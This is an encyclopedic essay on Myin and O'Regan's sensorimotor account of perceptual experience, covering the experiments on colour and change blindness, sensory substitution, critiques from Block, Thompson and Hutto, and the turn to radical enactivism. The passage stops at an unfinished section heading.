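# Erik Myin and Kevin O'Regan's sensorimotor account of perceptual experience

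## What does it mean to say that perceiving is something we do?

The sensorimotor account of perceptual experience is a theory in psychology and the philosophy of mind. On this theory, seeing, hearing or touching a thing consists in exploring it skilfully, and no process inside the head generates the experience. Its founding statement is *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness* (2001), by J. Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë. O'Regan is a psychologist in Paris who came to the subject from physics and from research on eye movements in reading. He and Erik Myin, a philosopher at the University of Antwerp, began to defend the theory together in 2002, at times with Noë.

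The puzzle they wanted to solve rests on a distinction that the philosopher Ned Block drew in 1995. A driver who notices a red traffic light can brake for it, mention it to a passenger and work out that she is going to be late. Block calls this availability for judgment, decision and speech "access consciousness". He calls what it is like for her to see the light "phenomenal consciousness". Access consciousness may be hard to build into a machine, but it can be explained in principle, since it consists of what someone can do with a piece of information. Phenomenal consciousness is harder to explain, because it seems impossible to show from facts about the brain why an experience feels as it does. The philosopher Joseph Levine named this problem the "explanatory gap" in 1983.

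In *Sensory consciousness explained (better) in terms of 'corporality' and 'alerting capacity'*, O'Regan, Myin and Noë (2005) use an invented case to show how hard the gap is to close. Suppose neural oscillations at 100 Hz reliably produced the sensation of red and oscillations at 200 Hz the sensation of green. The frequencies would not explain why each goes with its particular colour, and the reverse pairing would make just as much sense.

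The usual picture of vision leads to this problem. Light enters the eyes, the visual system processes it, and the brain builds a representation, an inner state that supposedly stands for something in the world. Then the representation somehow becomes conscious. Scientists have proposed several explanations for this last step, including coherent oscillations at 40 to 70 Hz and quantum processes in the microtubules of neurons. O'Regan and Noë reply that each proposal only moves the mystery somewhere else. Many branches of science study coherent oscillations that involve no consciousness, so we would still have to explain what is special about the ones in the brain.

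### The skill theory

O'Regan and Noë drop the assumption that the brain has to make a copy of the scene. On their view, the world can serve as its own "outside memory", because the perceiver can look at it whenever they want a detail. The impression of seeing everything at once comes from knowing that they can look at any part of the scene with a quick eye movement. O'Regan and Noë accept that the brain processes visual information and contains maps of the visual field, but they deny that activating such a map produces the experience.

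Some of their support for this comes from people who wore reversing spectacles. Ivo Kohler reported in 1951 that after 18 days one wearer, named Grill, saw vehicles driving on the correct side of the street while their licence plates still looked like mirror writing. If Grill had been consulting a single inner picture, it is hard to see how the vehicles in it could have moved to the correct side while their plates stayed reversed. The result is easier to explain if judging sides and reading are separate skills, which can adapt at different speeds.

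The perceiver has to know "sensorimotor contingencies", the laws by which sensory input changes when the perceiver or the object moves. O'Regan and Noë ask the reader to imagine engineers steering an underwater vessel around the wreck of the Titanic when a monster scrambles the control cable. The engineers can no longer tell what the dials and screens indicate, but they can work out which lights belong to the cameras and which levers move the arms by pressing buttons and watching what changes. The brain is in a similar position because nothing in a nerve signal itself marks it as visual.

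Some of these laws come from the perceiver's body. When the eye rotates, for example, the image shifts and distorts in a way that depends on the retina's curvature. Other laws come from the objects perceived. If the eye moves along a very long straight line, the same receptors stay stimulated, so the input does not change. This would be true even if the optic nerve were wired at random, so O'Regan and Noë think the brain can learn that the line is straight from such laws, but not from an inner image of the line.

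The idea can also be expressed mathematically. Pak (2023), in *Sensorimotor Contingencies*, describes a simple linear version in which a list of numbers *s* represents the current sensory input. Each action has a matrix *M*, which is the contingency, and the input after the action is *Ms*. This is a simplification, because real senses are not linear and this version assumes that only the agent's own actions change the input.

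Knowledge of the laws is practical, like knowing how to ride a bicycle. Few people could state how a convex surface should distort as they walk past it, yet they notice when new glasses make it distort wrongly. Daniel Hutto later objected that even this talk of knowledge reintroduces inner rules. To perceive something, a person must also be exercising the knowledge at that moment, and to be aware of it, she must use what she perceives in thought, planning or speech. For example, a driver deep in conversation can steer by the car ahead without noticing that it is red, and she becomes aware of the colour when she uses it in one of these ways.

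Myin and O'Regan's favorite example is the softness of a sponge. In *Skill, corporality and alerting capacity in an account of sensory consciousness*, O'Regan, Myin and Noë (2005) hold that to feel this softness is to be aware that one can press the sponge and that it will yield. The feel does not come from a softness detector in the fingertips. Driving a Porsche is a similar example on a larger scale. The car shoots forward at a touch of the accelerator and swerves at a touch of the wheel, whereas a tractor hardly responds. If the driver briefly closes her eyes, takes her foot off the pedal and lets go of the wheel, she gets very little input specific to the Porsche. She still has the experience of driving one because she is still relying on what would happen if she did something.

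The senses differ from each other in the same way. O'Regan and colleagues give a short list of what happens to the input when a perceiver moves:

| Action | Seeing | Hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Blink | Big change | No change |
| Move the eyes | The image slides across the retina | No change |
| Turn the head | Some changes in the flow of the image | Timing and loudness shift between the two ears |
| Move forward | The image expands | The sound grows louder in both ears |

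On the older view, which goes back to Johannes Müller in the nineteenth century, seeing differs from hearing because the signals travel along different nerves to different regions of the brain. But each region of cortex is made up of neurons, and its location does not explain why activity there should feel visual. On the skill theory, the rows of the table are part of the explanation, so if blinking cuts off the input, the perceiver is seeing.

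Myin's first contribution concerned the scope of this reasoning. The philosopher Andy Clark had argued that if a creature's skills give it access to which sense it is using, it has phenomenal feel. In *Perceptual consciousness, access to modality and skill theories* (2002), Myin and O'Regan agreed that a skill theory could account for feel, but thought Clark had relied too much on one kind of access. Skill gives a perceiver access to perceptual properties in general, including whether a thing is soft, red or round, as well as whether she is touching or seeing it. The other properties matter because knowing that one is seeing could not by itself explain why red looks different from green.

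They also wrote that the theory "dereifies" experience, meaning it stops treating experience as a thing. If an experience were an inner object with properties of its own, scientists would have to find the object and explain the properties. O'Regan and Noë had already called treating experience this way a category mistake, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's term for treating something as the wrong kind of thing. They argued that experiences are something people do, and so "the explanatory gap is no real gap at all". They accepted that experience has a qualitative character, but held that this character belongs to the activity.

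### What the brain does, if it does not produce the feel

An obvious worry is that a person without a working brain feels nothing, which nobody in this debate disputes. O'Regan and colleagues argue that neural activity makes the exploring possible, but the experience itself consists in exercising the skill. They compare this to how words have meaning. Nobody can write a word without letters, but the letters do not cause its meaning, which lies in how people use the word. On this view, a scientist who looks for the neurons that generate redness is looking for a cause that does not exist.

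Dreams make the distinction harder to defend, because a sleeper explores nothing and still seems to see. O'Regan and colleagues answer that the dreamer wrongly takes it for granted that more detail would appear if she moved her eyes. Similarly, a Porsche driver with closed eyes would go on enjoying the drive for a moment if everything but the seat were removed. This is a reasonable explanation of why dreams are convincing. But it also implies that a person can have the experience while the world contributes nothing at that moment. It is then less clear why the state of taking things for granted, which presumably depends on the sleeper's brain, should count only as an enabling condition.

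A more general complaint is that the theory redescribes the gap and leaves it open. O'Regan and colleagues took up this charge themselves. Their reply begins by dividing the problem. A conscious sensation, they say, is access consciousness of a sensation, and a sensation is a sensorimotor skill. Science can study access and it can study skills, so no mysterious remainder is left over. Several odd features of experience then fall into place. People cannot put the feel of red into words for the same reason that they cannot put into words how they tie their shoelaces. A feel seems private because it involves the perceiver's own possible actions. (They add two properties of sensory signals, corporality and alerting capacity, to explain why sensing has a feel at all when thinking does not.)

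They then compare the study of sensation with the history of biology. At the start of the twentieth century, they write, people took cell division, metabolism and respiration to be effects of an unexplained "vital essence". Today biologists regard these processes as what life is, and nobody looks for the essence. In the same way, people could come to regard the things we do when we perceive as what sensation is, and stop looking for something further that produces it.

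It could, but the two cases may differ in an important way. Cell division and respiration are things organisms do, and once biologists had explained how organisms do them, nobody could point to a further fact about life. Someone troubled by the explanatory gap thinks experience is such a further fact. She can grant every law that governs looking at a tomato, grant that the perceiver has access to them all, and still ask why any of this feels like something. O'Regan and colleagues partly admit the difficulty, since they allow that someone who hasn't adopted the sensorimotor approach could call their account mere description. Their answer works only for those who have adopted the approach, and they can only invite others to try it and see how much it explains.

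The sensorimotor account explains some things better than the alternatives. One can imagine the neural process for softness accompanying a feeling of hardness, because nothing in a description of neurons rules it out. It is much harder to imagine pressing something, having it give way under the fingers, and feeling it as hard. This is probably the best argument in Myin and O'Regan's work, and it concerns differences between feels. The argument is weaker for colour. Many people think they can imagine all the sensorimotor laws of red accompanying the look of green, and if they are right, the laws leave something out. So the account depends heavily on whether changing the laws changes the colours people see.

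### Experiments on colour

O'Regan and Noë proposed that seeing red is a matter of knowing how the input changes when the eyes move off a red patch or the patch tilts in the light. The centre of the retina has a yellowish pigment and far more colour-sensitive cones than the periphery, so every eye movement changes the signal in a way that depends on the colour. A computer could track a person's eyes and show a patch that is red whenever she looks straight at it and green whenever she looks away. O'Regan and Noë therefore predicted that, after enough practice, red in the centre and green at the edge would look like the same colour to her.

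In 2001 nobody had done exactly this. The closest experiment was another of Kohler's, in which people wore spectacles tinted blue on one side and yellow on the other and reported after some days that colours looked normal again. His reports were informal and other researchers criticised them, so Aline Bompas and O'Regan repeated the experiment with a blue left half and a yellow right half. After 40 minutes, the wearers' colour judgments shifted depending on which direction they moved their eyes, and the shift compensated for the tint. In a second, computer-controlled experiment, the same kind of shift appeared for brightness after 20 minutes.

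Bompas and O'Regan (2006), in *More evidence for sensorimotor adaptation in color perception*, then ran an experiment without the spectacles. Red spots appeared when people moved their eyes left, and green spots when they moved them right. Afterwards, people judged spots on the left as greener and spots on the right as redder than before. Richters and Eskew (2009) independently replicated this result in *Quantifying the effect of natural and arbitrary sensorimotor contingencies on chromatic judgments*. They gave 15 people 400 trials of the same pairing in a session of about 40 minutes. To make sure participants looked at both spots, the experimenters asked them whether the two had the same shape. The colour at which the spots looked equal shifted by 0.39 of a standard deviation of the observers' own judgments, roughly twice the smallest red-green difference that practised observers can detect.

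Even before training, people had called the left spot redder. Careful measurement showed that the monitor itself was faintly redder on that side, so the apparent learning might have been an existing bias wearing off. Richters and Eskew ran ten more people with the colours swapped, and the shift reversed to −0.40, moving them further from neutral, which rules out this explanation. In a last experiment they paired the colours with high and low tones instead of eye movements, and 15 people showed almost no shift (0.03). Movement seems to matter, although the task during training was also different.

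One of Richters and Eskew's results is awkward for the theory. People have spent their lives looking up at a blue sky, so spots that they look up at should seem a little too yellow. Instead, the upper spots looked bluer to seven observers. The same observers adapted readily, by 0.55, when the experimenters paired upward movements with blue. Richters and Eskew suggest that looking up and seeing blue may not go together often enough in Boston, where yellowish lamps often hang overhead. They may be right, but lifelong natural contingencies are supposed to give colours their everyday look, and the natural contingency they tested did not have the expected effect.

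The effect seems real but small. Someone who thinks that the brain generates colour sensations can accept all the figures above and explain them by saying that the brain might well recalibrate its colours according to where the eyes are going. Richters and Eskew compare their finding with the McCollough effect, an aftereffect in which the colour people see depends on the pattern they are looking at. Neither the spectacles nor the spots test the red-green prediction of 2001, because they tie colours to left and right rather than to centre and periphery.

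David Philipona and O'Regan treated each coloured surface as a rule that turns incoming light into reflected light, counting only what the eye's three types of cone can register. The rule is especially simple for a few surfaces, and these match the reds, yellows, greens and blues that speakers of 110 languages tend to single out with names. O'Regan and colleagues cite this work as a quantitative prediction of human colour categories. The prediction is impressive because the calculation includes nothing about culture or about the brain's wiring beyond the cones. However, the match is a correlation that would hold just as well if brains had evolved to represent how surfaces reflect light, and the calculation does not include any movement by the perceiver.

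### Seeing with the skin

If the laws define each sense, a person should be able to see through her skin, provided that the input obeys the laws of vision. Paul Bach-y-Rita and others had been more or less trying this since the 1960s, using a camera that drove a grid of vibrators, at most about 20 by 20, against a blind person's back or belly. Users mostly failed to identify objects while the camera stood still. They succeeded once they could move it themselves, and began to locate the objects out in the room rather than on their skin. After practicing with the vibrators on their backs, they could easily switch to their foreheads. When somebody moved the zoom control without warning, one user threw up his arms and leaned backwards to avoid an object "approaching" from the front, although the vibrators were on his back.

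A much simpler device shows what users may be picking up. Charles Lenay attached a single light sensor to the forefinger of a blind or blindfolded person, who heard a beep or felt a vibration whenever it pointed at a lamp. The geometry is easiest to write down if one supposes that the sensor sits on the forearm instead. Take the upper arm as one unit long, call its angle to the torso *α* and the angle between upper arm and forearm *β*. If the sensor stays on a lamp at distance *L*, then

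*L* = sin *α* − cos *α* · tan(*α* + *β*).

When the upper arm turns from 0° to 30°, the forearm must turn by 15° to stay on a lamp one unit away, or by about 27° if the lamp is two units away. The beep is the same in both cases, so only the law that links the two movements indicates the distance. People using such a device soon stop noticing beeps and sense something out in front of them, even when there is no signal.

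O'Regan and Noë conclude that users of the camera device do see, though poorly, because seeing comes in degrees and these users lack colour, stereo depth and most of the detail. The evidence better supports a more modest claim. It shows that active control matters and that people can come to perceive distant objects through touch. The evidence on whether the experience has a visual quality is mostly testimony. One blind woman, Pat Fletcher, says that she sees through a device that turns images into sound. However, users of the vibrators can still feel the buzzing on their skin if they attend to it, and some were disappointed that pictures of people they loved stirred no feeling in them. In 2005 O'Regan and colleagues noted that nobody had yet systematically analysed which laws the devices reproduce. Without that analysis, one cannot check whether devices that match the laws of vision more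 closely give a more visual experience.

The last of the standard examples is the rubber hand illusion. Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen hid a participant's arm behind a screen, put a rubber arm in view, and stroked both with brushes in time with each other. After about ten minutes, participants felt the touch on the rubber arm and felt that the arm was their own. O'Regan and colleagues take this to show that where we feel a touch depends on how touch and sight go together, not on where the nerves end. That seems right, but the participant sits still. He picks up a correlation between two senses, the kind of pairing that had no effect on colour when Richters and Eskew tried it with tones. O'Regan and colleagues expected a stronger illusion if the participant's own movements were involved, but said this had yet to be tested. Psychologists now also disagree about how much of the illusion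 is a response to suggestion, which is a concern for any experiment whose main result is what people say they feel.

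## Why does seeing a thing feel different from thinking about it?

The laws governing how a sponge yields when pressed may explain why it feels soft and not hard, but they do not explain why pressing it feels like anything at all, since someone who merely thinks about a sponge also knows that it yields. David Hume wrote that sensations have more "force" and "vivacity" than ideas, and Edmund Husserl wrote that a perceived object is present "in the flesh". O'Regan, Myin and Noë accepted these descriptions in their two papers of 2005 but wanted to explain what gives a seen thing this sensory presence.

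O'Regan and colleagues ask the reader to think of a grandmother. A person can recall the colour of her eyes, the sound of her voice or the smell of her perfume at will. They compare this to a party game in which a player reaches into an opaque bag and guesses what is inside. At first he feels edges and textures, then suddenly he feels a whole potato, although his fingers touch only small parts of it. The skill theory explains this by the player's knowledge of what he would feel if he touched more of the potato. But the remembered details are just as easy to reach, and the grandmother does not seem to be in the room, so something besides availability must explain why perceiving feels different from remembering.

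Now suppose that the grandmother really is in the room. If the woman blinks or turns her head, the signals from her eyes change drastically, while blinking does nothing to a memory. The 2005 papers call this property "corporality", the extent to which activity in a neural channel depends systematically on movements of the body. If the grandmother's glasses suddenly vanish, motion detectors in the woman's visual system respond, and her eyes jump to the spot before she decides to look. If a small event in her brain erased her memory of the glasses instead, she would find out only the next time she tried to recall them. This is a difference in "alerting capacity", the extent to which an input can cause automatic orienting that takes over the creature's mental resources.

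O'Regan and colleagues think that these two properties together are what people mean by "feel". Sensory signals respond so closely to the perceiver's body that they seem almost part of her, and she can't get away from them because they can interrupt whatever she is doing. Presence also comes in degrees: a vase in full view has a lot, a vase in the next room has none, and a vase half hidden behind a book falls in between, since a slight movement would bring the rest into view.

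### Placing experiences on a plot

If feel depends on corporality and alerting capacity, one can draw a chart with these two properties as its axes. O'Regan and colleagues did so in *Skill, corporality and alerting capacity* and called it a "phenomenality plot". The table gives their placements, with driving added from the companion paper.

| Experience | Corporality | Alerting capacity | Sensory feel |
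|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing, hearing, touching, smelling | High | High | Full |
| Pain | Lower, especially for headaches | Very high | Strong, sometimes with an "interior" quality |
| Proprioception (sensing where one's limbs are) | High | None | None |
| Vestibular sense (balance) | Present | None | None |
| Driving a Porsche | Intermediate | Intermediate | Some |
| Feeling rich | Little or none | Little or none | Slight |
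| Thinking and remembering | None | None | None |

Driving has less feel than seeing red because only a few movements, such as touching the wheel or the pedals, change the input in ways specific to the car. Being rich has even less feel. A rich person can do things with predictable results, like getting money from a cash machine, but nothing in her head alerts her when the bank loses her fortune.

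The papers rate the feeling of being rich slightly differently. *Skill, corporality and alerting capacity* gives it limited corporality and little alerting capacity, which makes it "somewhat, though not entirely, sensory". The companion paper first grants it a certain degree of corporality, then concludes that it has neither property, and near the end gives it intermediate amounts of both. The example is minor, but the inconsistency matters because O'Regan and colleagues write that both properties are objectively measurable, and that a scientist with an oscilloscope or a voltmeter should be able to find out how much of each a signal has. They give no units and no rule for combining the two scores.

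It is hard to see what rule could combine the scores for corporality and alerting capacity. If they are added, proprioception should feel about half as sensory as vision, but on this account it has no sensory nature at all. Multiplying them gives the right result for proprioception, which scores zero for alerting capacity. But it would also give obsessive thoughts no feel, since bodily movement doesn't affect them, and according to a note in the companion paper, they may have some because they take over the mind. The placements make more sense if alerting capacity determines how strongly we feel something and corporality determines something else, such as whether it seems to come from outside. O'Regan and colleagues came close to this idea when they suggested that headaches seem to be inside us because moving or pressing the head changes them so little.

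There is also a risk of fitting the scores to the answers, because everyone knows before drawing the chart that vision has a feel and arithmetic doesn't. The chart gives the vestibular sense no alerting capacity, on the grounds that a sudden tilt makes us adjust our posture without interrupting our thoughts. Seasickness may be a counterexample, because it does interrupt our thoughts.

The plot shows only how sensory an experience is. The two properties aren't supposed to make an experience conscious, since a thought can be fully conscious and have no sensory feel. A sensation is conscious through access, which means the person must be poised to use it in judgment and action.

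In an exchange with Ned Block about a 2011 book, O'Regan divided this access into two levels. An absent-minded driver who stops at a red light while chatting uses the fact that the laws of red currently hold. O'Regan is willing to say that the driver experiences the red, but not consciously, because the driver lacks access to the fact that he is using it. O'Regan also holds that whether an experience has "something it's like" is entirely independent of whether it is conscious. This seems to imply that there is something it is like for the driver to see a red he is not conscious of, which many philosophers would call a contradiction.

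### Changes that people miss

Alerting capacity also helps explain why a visual scene seems so complete. If the world serves as an outside memory, a viewer deals with only a small part of the scene at any moment and assumes she would notice a change anywhere else. She usually would, because sudden changes attract the eyes.

Studies of eye movements suggest that people do fetch visual details as they need them. In the 1970s George McConkie and Keith Rayner had a computer garble all the text on a screen except in a small window that followed the reader's gaze. People read almost normally as long as the window extended about four letters to the left of the point they were looking at and about fifteen to the right. In 1999 Michael Land and colleagues recorded where three people looked while making tea. Their eyes reached each object roughly half a second before their hands began to use it, and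 fewer than 5% of their glances went to things irrelevant to the task.

In *To See or Not to See*, Rensink, O'Regan and Clark (1997) alternated two versions of a photograph, with a grey blank of 80 milliseconds between successive images. The blank makes the whole screen flicker, which masks the local signal that would normally draw the eyes to the change. The experimenters used 48 colour scenes, and in each of them one thing changed colour, moved, or appeared and disappeared. Five other people had first described the scenes, so that the experimenters could separate things that at least three of them mentioned from things that nobody mentioned.

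Ten observers, who knew that something would change, took an average of 17.1 alternations (10.9 seconds) to find changes to the unmentioned things. For some pictures they needed more than 50 seconds. They found changes to the mentioned things in 4.7 seconds, even though these changes covered a smaller area. Without the blanks, they needed only 0.9 seconds. Rensink and colleagues then ruled out two simpler explanations. Showing each image without interruption for 560 milliseconds, which should leave enough time to store it, made no significant difference. People found the changes much faster when given a word naming the changing object, so the flicker had not made the objects hard to see.

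People can miss changes even without a blank that might wipe the old picture from the mind. In *"Mud Splashes" Render Picture Changes Invisible* (1996), O'Regan, Rensink and Clark left the picture on the screen and, at the moment of the change, flashed six small shapes over it, each about a tenth as wide as the picture. They reported in *Change-blindness as a result of 'mudsplashes'* (1999) that people can miss large changes even when none of the shapes covers the thing that changes.

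People rarely notice very slow changes, even without a distraction, because these changes don't produce the sudden visual signal that normally draws attention. In *Memory representations during slow change blindness*, Frey, Koenig and colleagues (2024) showed people a 20-second video in which a large central area changed colour over 16 seconds. They then immediately covered the area and asked whether a comparison picture matched what had just been there. Some participants saw a plain grey cover, which leaves fleeting visual memories intact, and others saw a busy cartoon, which disrupts them. Participants who missed the change had at least two memories of the scene. One was precise but fragile and reflected the most recent colours, while the other lasted longer but was too coarse for them to tell the stages of the change apart.

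O'Regan says the sensorimotor view led to the prediction of change blindness, although other researchers had already found that people miss changes made during an eye movement. Rensink and colleagues concluded that observers never form a complete, detailed representation of their surroundings. But their explanation includes a brief visual memory, which new images overwrite wherever the viewer is not paying attention. Later researchers found that people can remember a scene from both before and after a change and still miss the change, perhaps because they never compare the two memories. *Implicit Binding of Facial Features During Change Blindness* also reviews brain-recording studies in which the brain responded quickly to changes that observers did not report.

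So the experiments are good evidence against a lasting, detailed inner picture that a viewer can check for changes, but much weaker evidence against a detailed picture that lasts only a moment. Someone could have a rich picture before the change and another after it, and miss the difference because she keeps neither long enough to compare them. The precise, fragile memory that Frey and colleagues found fits this possibility fairly well. Ned Block, one of O'Regan's main opponents, is a co-author of that study.

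### Dreams and the question of which laws count

A dreamer's eyes send her no signals about the dragon in her dream, so the dragon has no corporality or alerting capacity, yet it seems to be there. On O'Regan and colleagues' general account of dreams, the dreamer, like someone who hallucinates, wrongly assumes that her input has both properties. A well-known way to find out whether one is dreaming is to try the light switch, which on this account tests for corporality. Mental images fade quickly because nothing in the world responds to support them.

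This answer weakens the claim about oscilloscopes. If a dreamed dragon with no measurable corporality can feel fully present, then the measurable property does not directly determine the feel. The dreamer's assumption determines it, and neither paper explains how to measure that assumption.

Block asked O'Regan which sensorimotor laws matter. One of Block's examples comes from Mel Goodale and Kelly Murphy, who had people reach for blocks at angles between 5 and 70 degrees from where they were looking. Their grip was about equally accurate across that range, though conscious discrimination at 70 degrees is roughly a tenth as good as at 5. So the laws that guide the hand seem to differ from those that shape the experience, and Block saw no way to pick out the right ones without appealing to conscious experience itself. O'Regan answered that every law that affects behaviour counts, so being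 able to step over a kerb without looking down is part of what it is like to see out of the corner of one's eye.

Block also challenged O'Regan to name one law common to seeing red, imagining red and dreaming of red. Laws about photoreceptors and moving surfaces don't qualify, because people can imagine red with their eyes closed. O'Regan replied that in all three cases the brain is "tuned" to the laws of red, rightly or wrongly. It can be in the state that normally goes with exploring a red surface, or the person can be mistaken about what her brain has detected. Block thought this conceded his point, because if a shared brain state explains the shared feel, then a brain in a vat in the same state would have the same experience without ever having had a body. O'Regan agreed, provided the vat supplied a perfect illusion of an environment and the brain had encoded a past that included seeing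 red things.

That is a large concession for a theory on which experience is something we do. O'Regan still insists that the brain state only enables an interaction with the world, and that the interaction explains why the experience is one of red, just as squeezing explains softness. Block replies that "soft" simply means yielding to pressure, and that nothing similar is true of "red". Block seems to have the stronger argument about what an experience requires while someone is having it. O'Regan could still be right that we have to look at the interaction to understand why the experience feels the way it does.

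In *Perceptual engagement*, a doctoral thesis that Myin co-supervised, Degenaar (2012) defends a more cautious version of the approach. In this version, experience depends on action but does not consist of it, and a person can be engaged with her surroundings without visibly moving.

### The missing subject

The philosopher Evan Thompson raises a different complaint in *Sensorimotor subjectivity and the enactive approach to experience*. He points out that when I grasp a bottle, I experience the bottle as something other than me but the grasping as mine, without having to look inward and identify the feeling as my own. Myin and O'Regan had tried to explain this subjective side in 2002 by arguing that a conscious experience is "for" the subject because she is devoting all her capacities to the thing she perceives. Thompson thinks this explains how the bottle becomes available to her, but not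 why the experience of grasping it feels like hers.

The theory also says that perceivers know sensorimotor laws, which requires a subject who can know them. O'Regan and Noë wrote that a missile guidance system has a kind of mastery of how its input changes while it tracks an aeroplane. Thompson replies that only the observer attributes this mastery to the missile, which has no point of view of its own. A bacterium swimming towards sugar does have a point of view, because it produces and maintains itself, and sugar counts as food only in relation to that activity.

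In an example from Block, someone deep in conversation suddenly notices a power drill that has been rattling outside for some time. O'Regan and Noë say she did not hear the drill before she noticed it, since she was not poised to make any use of the sound. Thompson says she did hear it, in the sense that she lived through the noise without attending to it, and he argues that a sound can attract her attention only if it is already affecting her. His argument bears directly on alerting capacity, which O'Regan and colleagues define by what a signal can do to attention. They could answer that the drill affected her auditory system before it affected her, and that a signal can trigger a reflex without anyone feeling it. That would explain how the noise caught her attention, but not why the experience is hers.

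O'Regan has since acknowledged that being conscious requires a self, and hopes that science will explain the self through its cognitive, attentional and social functions. This leaves most of the explanation to future work.

### Gaining and losing control

O'Regan (2023), in *How voluntary control over information and body movements determines "what it's like"*, gives the two properties different roles. Corporality, now called "bodiliness" again, helps to determine where an experience seems to come from. An experience seems to come from the outside world if the perceiver can change the signal by moving, the signal also changes on its own, and an object that gets in the way can interrupt it. Seeing a lamp meets all three conditions, but the lamp's afterimage meets none of them fully because it moves with the eye, and after a moment we attribute it to ourselves.

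O'Regan makes alerting capacity part of what he calls "imposingness", the degree to which an experience takes control away from us. A loud bang interrupts whatever we are doing. In vision, automatic eye movements take our gaze straight to whatever has just changed, so the whole scene seems to be on display. Touch lacks such a mechanism, which is why we don't constantly feel our socks. Pain takes over our movements, attention and motives all at once. Fear and anger do this too, but more diffusely, while we notice loneliness only when we reflect on it.

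This version deals with several problems in the earlier one. It no longer needs a rule for combining two scores, because each property explains a different aspect of experience. It also classifies some senses differently. The 2005 version treated smell as a typical sense alongside vision, but this one places it closer to the body, because sniffing changes the signal only slowly and the signal rarely changes on its own. In this version, the vestibular sense grabs our attention when we fall or lose our balance, but not while we are standing upright.

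O'Regan claims that losing control in these ways is a large part of what people mean when they say there is something it is like to be in pain, not that it produces a feeling. Critics will object that people mean something more, and O'Regan addresses this objection for hunger. On O'Regan's account, a lack of food changes what we are motivated to do, and "feeling hungry" is our name for noticing those changes, with no separate feeling of hunger causing them. The placements are easier to test than this claim about meaning. For example, O'Regan suggests that the five classic senses may have direct connections to brain areas where they can interrupt thinking, and that balance and proprioception may lack them. Anatomists could look for such connections, and psychologists could measure how much each kind of signal changes when people move, but O'Regan describes all of this as work still to be done.

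## How did this work lead to radical enactivism?

According to the sensorimotor account, perceivers know how their input would change if they moved. O'Regan, Myin and Noë meant practical knowledge, such as knowing how to tie shoelaces, but their wording often suggests knowledge of facts. In 2005 O'Regan and colleagues wrote that a Porsche driver relies on "implicit knowledge of what would happen now if you did certain things", and that to see red is to know "that laws typical of red" currently hold for the light the eye samples. Knowing *that* a law holds sounds like having a fact in mind. If the brain has to store such facts, the theory again relies on the inner representations that O'Regan and Noë set out to do without.

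### The trouble with knowing

Daniel Hutto, a philosopher then at the University of Hertfordshire, raised this problem in *Knowing what?* (2005), the article that followed theirs in the same journal issue. He agreed that the character of an experience depends on sensorimotor laws, but he objected to the claim that perceivers know them. He began with Gilbert Ryle's distinction between knowing how and knowing that. Ryle had argued that skill cannot consist in consulting rules, because a person would need more rules to tell her when to apply the first ones, and so on without end. Hutto thought O'Regan and Noë kept returning to rules, for instance when they wrote that the brain must "assume" or "conclude" that something is a hallucination.

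Hutto tested this by changing "knowing that" to "knowing how" in one of O'Regan and Noë's sentences. They had written that the feeling of seeing a stationary object consists in knowing that it would shift one way on the retina if the eyes moved left, and the other way if they moved right. The revised sentence implies that every perceiver has know-how about shifting images across her retina, which is hard to believe, since people could see long before anyone knew what a retina was.

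Hutto thinks seeing is more like breathing than like dancing. People can teach and be taught a skill such as tying laces, but hardly anyone learns to see by training. Breathing can also fail without any lack of knowledge. And a perceiver whose expectations turn out to be wrong is surprised but goes on seeing, so her experience can't simply consist of those expectations. A defender might say that imperfect knowledge gives an imperfect experience. Hutto replies that there are countless ways of getting the sensorimotor laws wrong, and if every one of them still comes with some experience, mastering the laws has no special connection with having experiences.

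Hutto's remedy was to delete the word "knowledge". On the revised theory, seeing a stationary object consists in the fact that its image would shift on the retina if the eyes moved, and the perceiver does not need to know this. Hutto admitted that few people would dispute what remains, the claim that seeing is an activity of exploring the world. He thought the claim was useful because it steers philosophers away from the idea of experience as an inner picture.

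The deletion creates a problem. An image would also shift across the retina of an anaesthetised patient if a surgeon turned her open eye, so the fact that it would shift cannot be enough for an experience. Hutto can answer that the patient is not exploring anything, but neither is a dreamer, who does have experiences. The older theory could at least explain dreams by the dreamer's mistaken assumptions.

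Myin adopted Hutto's view over the next few years. In 2006 he and L. De Nul sketched a radical version of the sensorimotor theory. In a more cautious 2009 handbook chapter, he and O'Regan made only weak claims about implicit knowledge but still allowed representations a role in visual processing. In *Enacting is Enough*, Myin and Hutto then stopped appealing to knowledge altogether.

Myin and Hutto were replying to the philosopher Dave Ward, who had explained colour experience by the perceiver's implicit knowledge that she can sort colours and tell them apart. This could mean only that she has these abilities and that they form a pattern. Psychologists can chart the pattern by asking people which patches look alike and placing similar colours close together in a three-dimensional space. But the chart summarises judgments that people make because of how colours look to them, so it cannot explain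 why colours look that way. Or it could mean that the perceiver or her brain somehow grasps the whole chart whenever she sees a colour. Myin and Hutto found no evidence that anyone's head contains such knowledge.

They concluded that being perceptually aware is simply exercising perceptual abilities over time. A lot happens in the brain during that time, but they think it is futile to look for a more basic process that gives rise to the awareness. This was a considerable change for Myin, who in 2005 had hoped that corporality and alerting capacity would explain why perceiving has a sensory feel.

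David Silverman thinks Myin gave up too much. In *Radicalizing enactivism*, Hutto and Myin (2013) objected to Noë's description of sensorimotor knowledge as the ground of a perceiver's dispositions to respond to things. They argued that this knowledge must then be something more than the dispositions, and that nobody can say what else it is without bringing in representations. In *Bodily skill and internal representation in sensorimotor perception*, Silverman (2017) answers that it is the ability to act in a way that is sensitive to the sensorimotor laws that currently hold, and that other abilities depend on it. For example, a person who lacked it could not catch a ball, because she could not adjust to how her input changes as she and the ball move.

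The difficult case for Silverman is someone who looks at a tomato with no plans for it, yet still has a sense of its hidden side. Silverman compares her to a guided missile whose target is dead centre in its sensor. The missile flies straight on, exactly like a missile that can only fly straight, but it is still using its sensitivity to the target because it would turn if the target moved. In the same way, the person looking at the tomato uses her skill even while she keeps still. Silverman borrows an analogy from the philosopher Martin Flament-Fultot to show that this requires no inner description of the tomato's far side. How a coiled spring will behave depends on how stiff it is now, and the spring contains no representation of its future behaviour.

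Silverman argues that the skill has to concern sensory changes, not just possibilities for action, using the example of people who wear goggles that swap left and right. Once they have adapted, they can do everything they did before, yet many report that the world still looks reversed. If only possible actions mattered, it should look normal again. But reports vary, and the argument fits less well with Grill, a wearer studied by Kohler, who came to see traffic on the correct side of the street.

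Silverman clearly answers the question of what the knowledge could be. He also narrows the dispute, since he is willing to speak of "attunement" instead of knowledge in infants and animals. But he cannot get an account of experience from the missile, because it has the right kind of sensitivity and presumably experiences nothing.

### The hard problem of content

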